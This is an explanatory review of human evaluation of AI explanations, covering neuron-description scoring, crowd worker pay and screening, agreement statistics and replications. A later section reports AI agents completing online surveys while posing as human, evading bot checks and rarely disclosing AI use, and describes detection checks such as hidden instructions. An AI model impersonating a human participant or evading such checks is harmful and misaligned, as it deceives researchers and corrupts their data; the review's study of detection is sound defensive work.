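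Oikarinen and colleagues tried a version that gives each combination of image and concept its own error rate, to allow for images that confuse everybody. It did slightly worse than the simple rule. But they tested it on ten neurons against the dataset's own labels, using classes chosen for their low ambiguity. Workers probably make the same mistakes more often with real descriptions. Agreement between workers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.40 in that test, compared with 0.27 and 0.19 for the two networks in the main study. One method in the main study sometimes produced the description "Undetermined Selectivity", and it isn't clear what a worker should select for that.

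Bayesian combination reduces the number of ratings needed by a factor of about three, compared with a factor of five in the 2025 version. Together with importance sampling, it lowers the estimated cost of the main study from about $90,000 to $2,160, a factor of roughly 40. The 2025 version gave $108,000 and $720 (roughly 150), and a workshop poster from the same year, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, gave $45,000 and $800 (roughly 60). The higher figure in each pair is an estimate of what a less efficient study would have cost, and it depends on the required accuracy and the assumed error rate. The method clearly saves a great deal, but I wouldn't rely on any particular multiple. The error rate is also specific to Mechanical Turk, so anyone using another platform would need to measure it again.

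### Which descriptions did best

The main study covers 100 randomly chosen neurons from a late layer of each of two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-B-16. Five methods described every neuron. Linear Explanations (here limited to one concept per neuron), CLIP-Dissect and INVERT choose from existing lists of concepts, while MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect use language models to write freer descriptions. The 2025 version used 90 images per description and two workers per image. The 2026 version used 180 images and three workers, for a total of 540,000 judgements.

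The table shows the average correlations from the 2026 version. In the "workers" columns, every image has the same 5% prior. In the "with SigLIP" columns, the prior is SigLIP's prediction for each image.

| Method | ResNet-50, workers | ResNet-50, with SigLIP | ViT-B-16, workers | ViT-B-16, with SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.126 | 0.180 | 0.102 | 0.245 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.102 | 0.136 | 0.093 | 0.157 |
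| INVERT | 0.098 | 0.147 | 0.064 | 0.117 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.101 | 0.118 | 0.069 | 0.090 |
| MAIA | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.056 | 0.126 |

Linear Explanations comes first in every column. Oikarinen and colleagues, two of whom developed both Linear Explanations and CLIP-Dissect, think this is because it is the only one of the five methods that tries to fit the whole range of activations, which is also what the score measures. Linear Explanations also did best in a separate test without crowd workers, in which the researchers used the descriptions to find neurons that could recognize classes from other datasets. On one dataset, though, the neurons it found beat those found through CLIP-Dissect by only 0.001.

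The result for Describe-and-Dissect is more surprising. Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*. In their study, workers who saw top-activating images were more than twice as likely to pick its description as that of the best rival, and the rivals included CLIP-Dissect. Here it is level with CLIP-Dissect on ResNet-50 and behind it on ViT-B-16. A description that captures the top images in detail can be too specific for the other images. But Bai and colleagues also tested other layers and used a different language model to write the descriptions, so the change in scoring method may not explain the whole reversal.

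The average correlations are all low, partly because some neurons have no single correct description. One in ResNet-50 fires for both trains and invertebrates. Workers' mistakes also lower the correlations, so an average of 0.1 is not due to poor descriptions alone. A few neurons in ViT-B-16 scored above 0.5, including one that seems to fire only for ibexes and mountain goats.

The researchers acknowledge several limits. They tested late layers of two networks, and other methods might do better elsewhere. Workers without specialist knowledge may favour simple descriptions over accurate technical ones. The score also covers only what activates a neuron, not its effect on the model's answer. This matters in practice because Huang and colleagues found that the neurons they studied had little or no causal effect on the concepts in the neurons' descriptions.

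### When the prior comes from another model

Using SigLIP's guess as the prior, unlike using it to choose images, makes the guess part of the score. Suppose SigLIP gives a 90% probability that an image contains the concept, and two of three workers say it doesn't. The odds fall from 9 to 2.7, which still gives a 73% probability that the concept is present, despite the workers' majority vote.

Adding SigLIP's prior changes the ranking. On ViT-B-16, MAIA ranks last by the workers' ratings alone. With the prior, it rises to third, and the order of all five methods matches the one SigLIP produces without human ratings. The lead of Linear Explanations over CLIP-Dissect on the same network grows from 0.008 (p = 0.43) to 0.088 (p = 0.004). The prior may favour Linear Explanations, because the version in the study also uses SigLIP to find its descriptions. Linear Explanations stayed first when SigLIP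 was replaced with its successor, SigLIP 2, but this is a weak check because the two models are closely related.

The reason to use the mixed score is that it was more accurate in the test with known labels. In that test, SigLIP alone did about as well as 800 human judgements per description, or as 100 human judgements combined with SigLIP's prior. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore recommend using SigLIP alone when the budget covers fewer than 100 judgements per description, the combination for 100 to 1,000, and people alone above that. The main study used 540, which is in the range for the combination. But the known labels were names of common objects and animals, which SigLIP recognizes unusually well, so workers' answers should count for more when the concepts are stranger. Researchers who use the combination should also publish the workers-only scores, as this study does.

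Other studies use people only to check automated scoring. *RouterInterp* (2026) describes experts, which are specialized parts of a language model. Two people labelled each of 150 examples, and the paper uses their agreement with a language model to justify letting that model do the scoring.

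## Recruiting workers, assigning items and measuring agreement

The workers who labelled images for neuron descriptions were wrong about 23% of the time, but other workers on another task could do much better or worse. Part of the difference comes from who researchers allow to take part, how much they pay and what they show each worker.

### Choosing, training and paying workers

The easiest way to screen workers on Mechanical Turk was by their record. DeYoung and colleagues needed people to highlight all the evidence for each answer in BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles. They accepted only workers from five English-speaking countries with more than 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 98%. Saha and colleagues required 1,000 approved tasks and a rate above 96%. These filters keep out people who can't read the text or who regularly submit junk. But Amazon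 automatically approved work that a requester neither approved nor rejected, so a high approval rate was not strong evidence that a worker was careful.

It is better to test workers on the task itself. Saha and colleagues let people write or judge if-then rules only after they had filled in the blank correctly in every sentence of a short test, with at most three attempts. Passing shows that a worker understands the sentences, but not that they can tell a general rule from a narrow one. DeYoung and colleagues used a check closer to the real task. They hired two people through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, to highlight film reviews, and compared their own highlights on six reviews with each person's.

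Workers who pass a test can still interpret a criterion differently, and a training example reduces this risk. Saha and colleagues showed workers a sentence about a man too weak to lift his son and a good rule for it: if X is weak, X might not be able to lift Y. The instructions for the fact-checking rankings in *Towards Explainable Fact Checking* explained how to enter a tie but gave no example of an explanation with good or bad coverage. The lack of an example probably contributed to a failed replication of the study, described below.

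Low pay encourages skimming, and researchers can easily underpay by accident. DeYoung and colleagues paid $1.50 per BoolQ document. Each document took 21 minutes on average, so workers earned about $4.30 an hour. They call the low rate "unintended" because they had expected the task to go faster. A pilot with a few workers would have shown them how long it took.

A fixed payment per task always rewards speed, even when the average hourly wage is reasonable. Saha and colleagues paid 15 cents per comparison and give the hourly wage as $12 to $15, so a worker had 36 to 45 seconds to compare two rules on three criteria. A worker who spent two minutes thinking about whether a rule generalizes would have earned $4.50 an hour. The problem is smaller if researchers base the payment on the time a careful worker needs. For *ReproHum #0087-01*, a repeat of the fact-checking rankings, Loakman and Lin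 estimated that the task would take an hour and a quarter, paid £15, and checked afterwards that the estimate was right.

Attention checks catch some of the workers who skim. Researchers have to decide how to treat workers who fail these checks before they look at the data, because it is tempting to drop those whose answers go against the result they want. Thomson, Reiter and Belz, in *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP*, list ad hoc exclusion of participants and responses among the flaws they found in published experiments.

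### What each worker sees

Workers get tired, learn from earlier items and compare each new item with the last one. If everyone sees the items in the same order, these effects always fall on the same items. In *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) gave each worker 25 questions from a pool of 100 and randomized the order separately for each worker. The questions came from HotpotQA, where a system has to answer from several Wikipedia articles and pick out the sentences that support its answer.

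When workers see several explanations side by side, the researcher should also hide which system produced each one and shuffle their positions. In the fact-checking study, the order of the three explanations varied by claim but was the same for every rater. Varying the order by claim keeps a system from benefiting if raters prefer the left-hand column. That preference can still inflate agreement between raters who see the same order, so a separate shuffle for each rater would be safer.

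The raters in the original fact-checking study were colleagues of the researchers. Even with shuffling, colleagues may recognize a system's style or know which result the researchers hope for. Strangers on a crowd platform are less likely to do either.

The researcher must also decide whether each worker judges one system or several. In a within-participant design, every worker judges all the systems, so a harsh worker is harsh to all of them and the harshness cancels out of the comparison. The drawback is that one system affects how workers see the next. A mediocre explanation looks good after a terrible one, and someone who has already read about a question knows its answer. (The rotating groups in the study by Shen and colleagues let each worker see every length of rationale without seeing any review twice.)

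Schuff and colleagues tested ten real systems and five artificial ones, such as one that gives the right answer but supports it with randomly chosen sentences. They used a between-participant design, in which each of 75 Mechanical Turk workers judged only one system. One reason for this design is that the researchers also asked about the system as a whole, including how usable it was and how much mental effort it took, and a worker who has seen five systems can't easily answer such questions about one of them.

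The drawback is that only five people rate each system. A system that happens to get two generous workers will look better than it is, and each question about usability and effort gets only five answers per system. Most of the rank correlations that Schuff and colleagues found between automatic scores and human ratings are below 0.5. They take this as evidence that the automatic scores are poor measures of what users want. That is plausible given similar results elsewhere, but noise from such small panels would also lower the correlations.

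### When a crowd is the wrong panel

Some judgements need knowledge that screening can't supply. A worker judging whether highlighted words support the relation label "subsidiary of" must know how the dataset defines that relation, but probably won't. A page of definitions may be enough when the task has a handful of labels, but not when it involves medical research.

One of the datasets in ERASER consists of full articles about clinical trials, averaging nearly 4,800 words and punctuation marks. The reader must decide whether a treatment significantly raised an outcome, significantly lowered it or made no significant difference, and mark the evidence. DeYoung and colleagues hired four medical professionals through Upwork after a trial run on three articles. They paid an average of $13 per article, or about $25 an hour at 31 minutes per article.

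Each BoolQ document needed three workers at $1.50 each, so it cost $4.50. At $12 an hour, each worker's 21 minutes would have cost $4.20, or $12.60 for three workers before fees. Paying the crowd fairly would therefore have cost almost as much per document as paying one expert, even though the crowd's documents were less than a third as long.

DeYoung and colleagues had only one expert mark each article. They expected agreement to be high because of the experts' training, and did not measure it. Experts can disagree too, so having two of them mark even 20 of the 125 articles would have been worth the extra cost of about $260.

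### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of agreement between two raters is the share of items to which they give the same answer. This share can be misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose that two raters judge 100 explanations, each says "supports" 90% of the time, and they agree on 88 of them. If they had answered independently at those rates, they would still be expected to agree on 82.

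| | B says "supports" | B says "doesn't support" |
|---|---|---|
| A says "supports" | 84 | 6 |
| A says "doesn't support" | 6 | 4 |

If both had answered at random, but with the same 90% rate, they would both have said "supports" for 81% of explanations (0.9 × 0.9) and both have said "doesn't support" for 1% (0.1 × 0.1). They would have agreed 82% of the time without reading anything. Cohen's kappa measures how far the observed agreement, pₒ, exceeds this chance agreement, pₑ, as a fraction of the most it could exceed it:

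κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the level of agreement expected by chance. The table shows that 0.33 is a fair description of these raters, because B rejects only four in ten of the explanations that A rejects, and the purpose of the evaluation is usually to find the bad explanations. If each rater had said "supports" half the time and they had still agreed on 88% of the explanations, kappa would have been 0.76.

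When workers reject few explanations, a handful of disagreements can produce a low kappa even if the raters are good. In the study by Narang and colleagues, for example, the crowd approved 94% of one model's film-review explanations. It helps to report the percent agreement and the share of each answer alongside kappa. Researchers can also mix in deliberately bad explanations, such as random highlights, to see whether workers reject them.

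Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two raters. For each item, it uses the share of rater pairs that agree. If five workers split four to one, six of the ten pairs agree, or 60%. The average of these shares over all items replaces pₒ, and pₑ is calculated from how often the whole panel uses each answer.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ,

where Dₒ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between ratings picked at random from the whole set. It has two practical advantages. It allows for missing ratings, which are common when workers come and go, and the researcher can define disagreement to suit the scale, so that giving an explanation 1 and 5 is worse than giving it 4 and 5. The choice makes a difference. When a team at Peking University recalculated alpha for the original fact-checking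 rankings, in a paper also titled *ReproHum #0087-01*, it was 0.05 with the ranks as unordered categories and 0.12 with the ranks in order.

### What the published values imply

Saha and colleagues report alphas among their three raters of 0.63 for grammaticality, 0.51 for supportiveness and 0.45 for generalizability on the easy sentences, and 0.61, 0.43 and 0.37 on the hard ones. They describe this as moderate agreement.

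Ji, Ke and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Commonsense Explanation by Extracting Bridge Concepts from Reasoning Paths*, built a model that explains what is wrong with statements such as "He eats his chips with toothpaste". Five raters compared its explanations with those of other models, and they agreed less about fluency (Fleiss' kappa 0.25) than about reasonability or informativeness (0.43 for both). The researchers say that raters' preferences about fluency varied because GPT-2, the strongest competing model, also produces fluent text.

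The lower kappa for fluency may simply result from the number of ties. Against GPT-2, the new model won 20% of the fluency comparisons, lost 10% and tied 70%. Raters who answered at random in those proportions would agree 54% of the time, compared with 34% for reasonability, where the verdicts were more evenly spread. If the kappas describe the comparison with GPT-2 and individual raters answered in roughly the published proportions, the raters agreed about 65% of the time on fluency and 62% on reasonability.

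DeYoung and colleagues report much higher agreement on human highlights, with kappas between 0.62 and 0.85 for six datasets. But the figures for BoolQ (0.62), the film reviews (0.71) and e-SNLI (0.74) can't be compared with kappas between pairs of raters, because they compare each person's highlights with a majority vote that included that person. With three people, this inflates kappa a great deal. If three people each tossed a coin for every word, each would match the majority 75% of the time, for a kappa of 0.5, even though their kappa with one another would be 0.

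The values for explanation ratings are low by the standards of most measurement, but they describe a single rater, and researchers normally combine several. If ρ is the correlation between two raters' scores for the same item, the average of k raters has a reliability of

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

With alpha as an estimate of ρ, three raters have a combined reliability of 0.64 when alpha is 0.37 and 0.84 when it is 0.63. A system's score also averages over many items, so it can be quite stable even when raters often disagree about a particular explanation. An alpha of 0.37 is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to identify individual bad explanations or test whether an automatic measure agrees with people item by item.

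### Disagreement that isn't error

Kappa and alpha treat every disagreement as noise. Schuff and colleagues argue that this is wrong for explanations, because an explanation's quality depends on who receives it. A heat map over a text may be enough for a developer but useless to a customer who has never seen one. They therefore call explanation quality "intersubjective", meaning that people with similar goals and knowledge can assess it objectively, but there may be no answer that holds for everyone.

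Suppose that five doctors and five lay readers judge a set of medical explanations. Half of the explanations are technical but wrong, and all the lay readers rate them "convincing" while all the doctors rate them "not convincing". The other half are correct but badly written, and both groups give the opposite ratings. Only 20 of the 45 pairs of raters agree on each item, so Fleiss' kappa is −0.11, which is worse than chance. Yet every rater is consistent, and each group is unanimous. A majority vote would tie on every item, and breaking the ties at random would hide the difference between doctors and lay readers, which is the one interesting result.

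When researchers know what divides the raters, they can recruit the groups separately and report a score for each. Disagreement is harder to handle when they don't know. Asking the same people to judge some items again a few weeks later can help, since careless answers are more likely to change than considered opinions. If raters agree with themselves much more than they agree with one another, at least part of the disagreement reflects real differences of opinion.

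Researchers can also ask raters for their reasons. In *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues had Mechanical Turk workers judge how relevant web pages were to search topics and give a reason for each judgement. From more than 10,000 judgements, they conclude that asking for reasons makes the judgements more reliable and reduces the need to check them against expert answers. Workers with some experience of the task took almost no extra time to give reasons.

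Judging a web page is not the same as judging an explanation, but the two tasks are similar enough that the result will probably carry over. A worker who answers "doesn't support" could copy the phrase that fails, or name what is missing. This makes it harder to answer without reading, and it lets the researcher see whether two people who disagree have noticed different things or understood the question differently. (Workers may of course ask a language model to write the reason.)

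### How much 500 ratings are worth

Narang and colleagues collected 500 judgements for each dataset by asking five workers about each of 100 explanations. Workers who judge the same explanation tend to give similar answers, so each additional answer adds less information than the first. A margin of error that treats the 500 judgements as independent would therefore be too small.

The design effect measures the loss. With m ratings per item and a correlation of ρ between ratings of the same item, n ratings are worth only

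n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For five ratings per item and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so 500 ratings are worth about 167. If 70% of the ratings are "supports", the margin of error is about 7 percentage points instead of 4.

Adding more raters per explanation hardly helps, since ten ratings of each of the 100 explanations would be worth 182 independent ratings, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 200. One rating of each of 500 explanations would cost the same as the original design and be worth 500 independent ratings. The researcher can't measure agreement with only one rating per explanation, so a sensible compromise is to have several people rate a small share of the explanations and one person rate each of the others. This only works for estimating a system's average score. If the score of each individual explanation matters, each one needs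 several raters.

The more the raters agree, the less information an extra rater per item adds. In the example with the two raters, the correlation between their answers is 0.33, the same as kappa. Five such raters on each of 100 items would give 500 ratings, but only as much information as 214 independent ones. Disagreement still isn't desirable, since careless raters also pull a score towards whatever they answer when they aren't reading.

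The same arithmetic applies to ratings by the same worker. In Schuff and colleagues' design, five workers rated 25 questions each, giving 125 ratings of every system. If a worker's ratings have a pairwise correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, and the 125 ratings carry about as much information as 37 independent ratings. A statistical model with separate terms for workers and items can account for both kinds of overlap. When the same people judge the same items for two systems, much of the shared variation cancels out in the difference between the systems' scores, so a paired comparison loses less precision than these figures suggest.

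### Repeating a published evaluation

Agreement within a panel is weak evidence that a new panel would reach the same result. Repeating the study tests this directly. ReproHum, a project that coordinates laboratories to repeat human evaluations of language systems, has done this twice for coverage, one of the fact-checking study's criteria.

In the original study (Atanasova et al., 2020), three raters ranked three explanations of the verdict on a claim: the fact-checkers' own justification, one from a model trained both to explain and to predict the verdict, and one from a model trained only to explain. Loakman and Lin in Britain and the team at Peking University each recruited three PhD students and used the same 40 claims and nearly the same instructions. None of the three panels was crowdsourced. The table gives the mean ranks for coverage, where lower is better.

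| Explanation | Original | British repeat | Peking repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checkers' own justification | 1.48 | 1.58 | 2.18 |
| Model trained to explain and predict | 1.68 | 1.83 | 1.62 |
| Model trained only to explain | 1.89 | 2.03 | 1.93 |

The British repeat gives the same order as the original. In the Peking repeat, all three raters rank the fact-checkers' justification last, although it came first in the original. The only finding common to both repeats is that the model trained on both tasks beats the other model.

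*The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz and Thomson, 2024) reports a correlation with the original of 0.99 for the British repeat and −0.43 for the Peking repeat. These numbers are less informative than they look, because there were only three systems, and two panels ranking them at random would produce the same order one time in six.

Across all 120 individual explanations, the British raters' mean ranks have a correlation of 0.54 with the original ones, which is about as high as the raters' reliability allows. The published alpha was 0.26 in the original and 0.35 in the British repeat, so the mean ranks of three raters have reliabilities of about 0.51 and 0.62. Even if the two panels were judging exactly the same quality, the expected correlation would be √(0.51 × 0.62), or 0.56.

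The Peking team examined individual items to find out why its result differed. One item was the claim, rated false, that the investor Warren Buffett had called a scheme of Jeff Greene's "financial weapons of mass destruction". In their justification, the fact-checkers explained that Buffett had criticized a type of investment, not Greene personally. All three original raters ranked this justification first, but all three Peking raters ranked it last, preferring an explanation that mostly repeats the claim.

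From such cases, the team concludes that the original raters judged whether the verdict follows from the explanation, while its own raters judged whether the explanation covers the information in the claim. According to the instructions, a good explanation "doesn't miss any important points that contribute to the fact-check". This fits the original raters' reading better but doesn't rule out the other, and an example in the instructions would have settled which was meant. Each panel was unanimous about the justification for the Buffett claim, so measuring agreement within a panel could not have revealed that the two panels read the criterion differently.

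Huidrom and Belz (2025), in *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations*, gave the same task to three groups of language models. All three ranked the fact-checkers' justification first, though one did so by only 0.01 of a rank. Huidrom and Belz infer that the Peking result is probably the wrong one. The models' rankings support the view that the original reading is the more natural one. But if the two panels answered different questions, the wording is at fault and neither result is wrong.

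Both teams recalculated the mean ranks from the original raters' answers and came close to the published figures, but neither matched them exactly. For alpha, the original paper reports 0.26, Loakman and Lin calculated 0.27, and the Peking team calculated 0.12, which it checked with two separate tools. Researchers who publish their ratings should also publish the script they used to analyse them.

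The fact-checking study is one of nine experiments whose repeats ReproHum's partners reported in 2024, after an earlier batch in 2023. Most of the nine concern other kinds of generated text. Across the 14 repeats in the 2024 batch, 87 of 113 pairwise comparisons between systems (77%) agreed with the original results, compared with about half expected by chance.

Belz and Thomson find that larger panels tend to give more repeatable scores. They measure the spread between the original and repeated scores as a percentage, and count anything up to about 10% as good. With around 40 raters or more in the repeat, the average spread was between 3% and 35%, and with two to four raters it was between 18% and 150%. Panel size may not fully explain this difference, since the large panels mostly judged simple qualities such as clarity, while the small ones did harder tasks such as counting repetitions.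 Belz and Thomson also question whether agreement between raters is the right test of an experiment's quality, because the systems can keep the same ranking even when their scores change.

The 77% probably makes the field look better than it is, because the repeated experiments come from the small share of papers that could be repeated at all. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) looked for studies to repeat in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* and found that only 13% of papers met their conditions, which included sufficiently low barriers to repeating the work. Even so, Thomson and colleagues found flaws in every experiment they selected, including mistakes in the published numbers and cases where researchers had loaded the wrong system's outputs for people to judge.

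## Language models used by workers and in place of workers

All the methods described so far assume that a person gave each answer. But a worker can now paste the task into a chatbot and submit its answer, and a researcher can collect ratings from a language model instead of workers.

### How often workers use AI

In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) gave 250 people a short survey about drones, with multiple-choice and written questions. In the standard version, the researchers suspected AI use in 8% of the responses from Prolific and 83.7% of those from Mechanical Turk.

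The researchers had no way to know who had used AI, so they relied mainly on records of copying and pasting. They flagged people who copied a passage of the survey and pasted in a passage from elsewhere, and people who pasted text at least once per written question. They also flagged anyone who admitted to using AI. These rules miss people who retype a chatbot's answer and wrongly flag people who draft their answers in a separate editor.

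The samples were small. The 8% is four people out of 50, which is compatible with a true rate from 3% to 19%. In two other Prolific groups of 50, the researchers flagged one person in one group and nobody in the other. The Mechanical Turk figure is 41 out of 49, but 20 of the 49 responses came from closely related internet addresses, so some of these workers may have been the same person. Now that Mechanical Turk has closed, the figure matters mostly as a warning about studies that recruited there after chatbots became popular.

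Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected written answers from crowd workers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed AI-generated answers. The resulting 44% is a share of researchers, not of answers, and one suspicious answer in ten years would be enough to count. Others may have had AI-generated answers and missed them. The abstract adds that "half were unsure what precautions to take", which sounds like half of the 44. It was actually five people, half of the ten who had expected AI use and done nothing about it. (Nine of the 155 researchers admitted using AI to fill in this survey.)

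The most direct evidence of how often workers use language models comes from workers who donated their ChatGPT histories. Guntuku (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated but Routinely Approved*, matched the histories of weekly ChatGPT users to 712,930 submissions on one research platform. Of these workers, 68% had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but they used it in only 1% of submissions, and 5% of the workers made 64% of the assisted submissions. The 1% could be too low, because the histories don't include other chatbots and workers who cheat heavily may be unwilling to donate theirs.

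A large share of workers can have used AI at some point even when very few answers are affected. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a survey of about 800 Prolific participants in which roughly a third had used AI for written answers at some point, but this doesn't mean a third of Prolific data comes from chatbots. Individual studies can still be affected much more than average. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports studies in which up to 45% of submissions showed evident signs of AI.

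### Agents that complete studies by themselves

An agent, which is a language model connected to software that reads web pages, clicks and types, can complete a study without a person. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built one that evaded detection 99.8% of the time, according to 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys Scientists Rely On*.

In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents can now complete surveys cheaply. They ran nine agents 40 times each through a survey that 3,242 people had also taken. Three "open" agents combined a downloadable model with a free browser extension on a powerful desktop computer, so each extra survey cost only electricity. Two "mixed" agents used the same extension with a commercial model, and four were commercial products.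 The mixed and commercial agents cost between 4 cents and $1.81 per survey. People were paid £0.75, about a dollar, which is more than the running cost of every agent except the most expensive, leaving aside the hardware.

The table shows the share of runs that each check caught, as a range across the agents of each type.

| Check | Open agents | Mixed agents | Commercial agents |
|---|---|---|---|
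| Hidden instruction to insert certain words | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Record of attempts to paste | 0% | 0% | 0% or 100% |
| reCAPTCHA, Google's automatic bot score | 8–30% | 0% | 0–100% |
| Invisible box that people can't tick | 50–70% | 80–95% | 3–100% |
| Question about AI use | 0% | 0–40% | 0–8% |

Rilla and colleagues conclude that no single check reliably catches every agent. But in their data three checks together would have caught every run. The hidden instruction caught all the open and mixed agents, paste records caught two of the commercial agents every time, and reCAPTCHA caught the other two every time. This may not last, because nobody had adapted the agents to evade these checks. (Hidden text can also trap people who use screen readers.)

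The agents differed from people far more in their written answers than in their timing or ratings. However, the researchers compared the average agent with the average person, so we can't tell from this how often a researcher could recognize a single written answer as an agent's.

Researchers disagree about how many AI agents take part in real studies. Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. They detected agents in 11% to 16% of Mechanical Turk responses and in 1% or less on the other platforms, but the Mechanical Turk cases looked more like older scripted bots than AI agents. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (2026) reports that 6% to 41% of participants failed its AI tests, depending on the platform, compared with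 2.4% of people tested in person.

The second study may overestimate the problem, since people who take a survey in person are probably more careful than people online, some of whom could rush and fail the tests without using AI. The first depends on a detector built by Prolific, which also funded the study and employs its lead author. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the detector caught all 125 test surveys that agents completed and flagged none of the 124 that people completed. Westwood objects that outsiders can't examine the detector. The test also covered only four well-known commercial chatbots and one of Prolific's own agents, so it provides little evidence about free agents like those of Rilla and colleagues.

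In *Reply to Westwood* (2026), Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, two of whom have ties to Prolific, complain that Westwood withheld his code. They also make a fair distinction between completing one survey from a link, which he demonstrated, and maintaining an account on a platform that verifies identities and monitors behavior across many studies. Agents were probably rare on well-run platforms in early 2026, though cheap agents give people more reason to try using them. For now the choice of platform matters more, because Gordon and colleagues found that differences in response quality between platforms were several times larger than the effects of agents or AI help.

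### What each defence catches

Keystroke and paste records catch workers who paste in a chatbot's answers, which is the easiest way to use one. They miss some agents, but Xu and Malkin noticed that Anthropic's browser agent filled in text boxes without producing any keyboard events, which is itself a sign of automation. Blocking paste is less useful than recording it. When Xu and Malkin blocked it for 51 Mechanical Turk workers, 29% gave junk answers (one answered "traffic jam" to a question about data policies), and seven seemed to have disabled the survey's tracking code.

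Completion time is a poor guide to whether a worker used AI. Of the 44 researchers who had noticed AI use, 64% mentioned unusually fast completion as a sign. But Xu and Malkin's suspected AI users took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else. This difference was not significant, and it may be a difference between platforms, since 41 of the 46 suspects came from Mechanical Turk and nearly everyone else came from Prolific. The open agents took a median of five to ten minutes over a survey that paid people for five minutes. A minimum time is still worth setting because it catches people who click through without reading.

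Some AI agents comply when a survey asks participants not to use AI. Anthropic's agent completed 17 of 30 surveys without this request and none of 30 with it. Perplexity's completed 21 of 30 without it and seven with it. When the surveys asked about AI use, the agents that finished nearly always disclosed it. The agents in the study by Rilla and colleagues almost never did, probably because they were instructed to pose as human. Asking people not to use AI reduced the number flagged on Prolific from four to zero, which is too small a change to prove anything.

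*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that gives workers credit for agreeing with each other in ways that a language model's answers don't already predict. The method doesn't need behavioral records.

Suppose a model approves 100 explanations. Two careful workers each reject 30 of them and give the same verdict on 80. If we instead compare one worker's verdict on an explanation with the other's verdict on a different, randomly chosen one, they match 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The score is the difference, 0.80 − 0.58 = 0.22. A worker who copies the model approves all 100 and so matches a careful worker 70% of the time, whether the explanations are the same or different, which gives a score of 0. The calculation is the same for explanations that the model rejects, and the final score is a weighted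 average of the two scores.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method by replacing some real workers with simulated cheats who copied GPT-4, answered at random, or nearly always gave the most common answer. On a set of 10,461 comparisons between chatbot answers, a real worker outscored a cheat in 85% of random pairs, compared with 70% when the method did not use the model's answers. On three sets of labels for offensive comments, the gain was only one or two points.

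The method works best when the researcher uses the same model as the workers who cheat. It also needs many answers per worker. Workers in these datasets labelled about 73 or 180 items on average, far more than the 10 to 25 that many explanation studies assign. An honest worker with unusual opinions would also score badly.

### When the answer is a click

Zhang and colleagues designed their method for multiple-choice labels, which is unusual. Xu and Malkin count AI use only if it helped with a written answer, and Velutharambath and colleagues asked only about free text, but workers mostly rate explanations by clicking. A worker who copies a film review and its explanation into a chatbot, reads that the explanation supports the label, and clicks "yes" leaves no paste record in the study. Paste records were the only check in the table above that caught more than 15% of runs by Perplexity's agent,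 so the agent would usually have gone undetected in a study with only clicked answers.

Half of the assisted submissions in Guntuku's data involved answers chosen from a fixed set, which the platform's detector for AI-written text doesn't cover. Phelim Bradley, Prolific's chief executive, says the company has also had a check for non-human behavior on every question since February 2026. That check is aimed at agents, not at people who consult a chatbot and then click an answer themselves.

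Workers have less reason to use a language model for ratings than for written answers, since a lazy worker can click at random even faster. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (2026) puts reported use of language models near one third in text-rich crowd work. The rate is probably lower for ratings, but nobody seems to have measured it for evaluations of explanations. To check for model use, researchers can record when workers copy the item or leave the page, and ask for a short written reason on a few items. High agreement between workers doesn't rule out model use, because workers who consult the same model will agree with each other, which raises kappa.

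### Language models as judges

Some workers may already use language models to produce their ratings, and researchers can also ask the models for ratings directly. The CounterEval ratings were collected partly for this purpose. Domnich and colleagues averaged the ratings for each of the 30 scenarios on each of the eight criteria, which gave 240 averages, and classed each average as low, medium or high. They then asked language models to predict the classes. GPT-4 was right up to 63% of the time without training on the ratings. After training on 80% of the averages, two Llama models were right on 85% of the rest, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing.

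This test is fairly easy, because the models had already seen the same scenarios rated on other criteria, and most of the criteria are correlated. When the researchers held out six scenarios, the larger Llama model reached 81% and the smaller one 74%. The larger model was right about feasibility 67% of the time and about trust only 50%, which matters because these two criteria best predict satisfaction. All these figures are rough, since each test set had 48 ratings.

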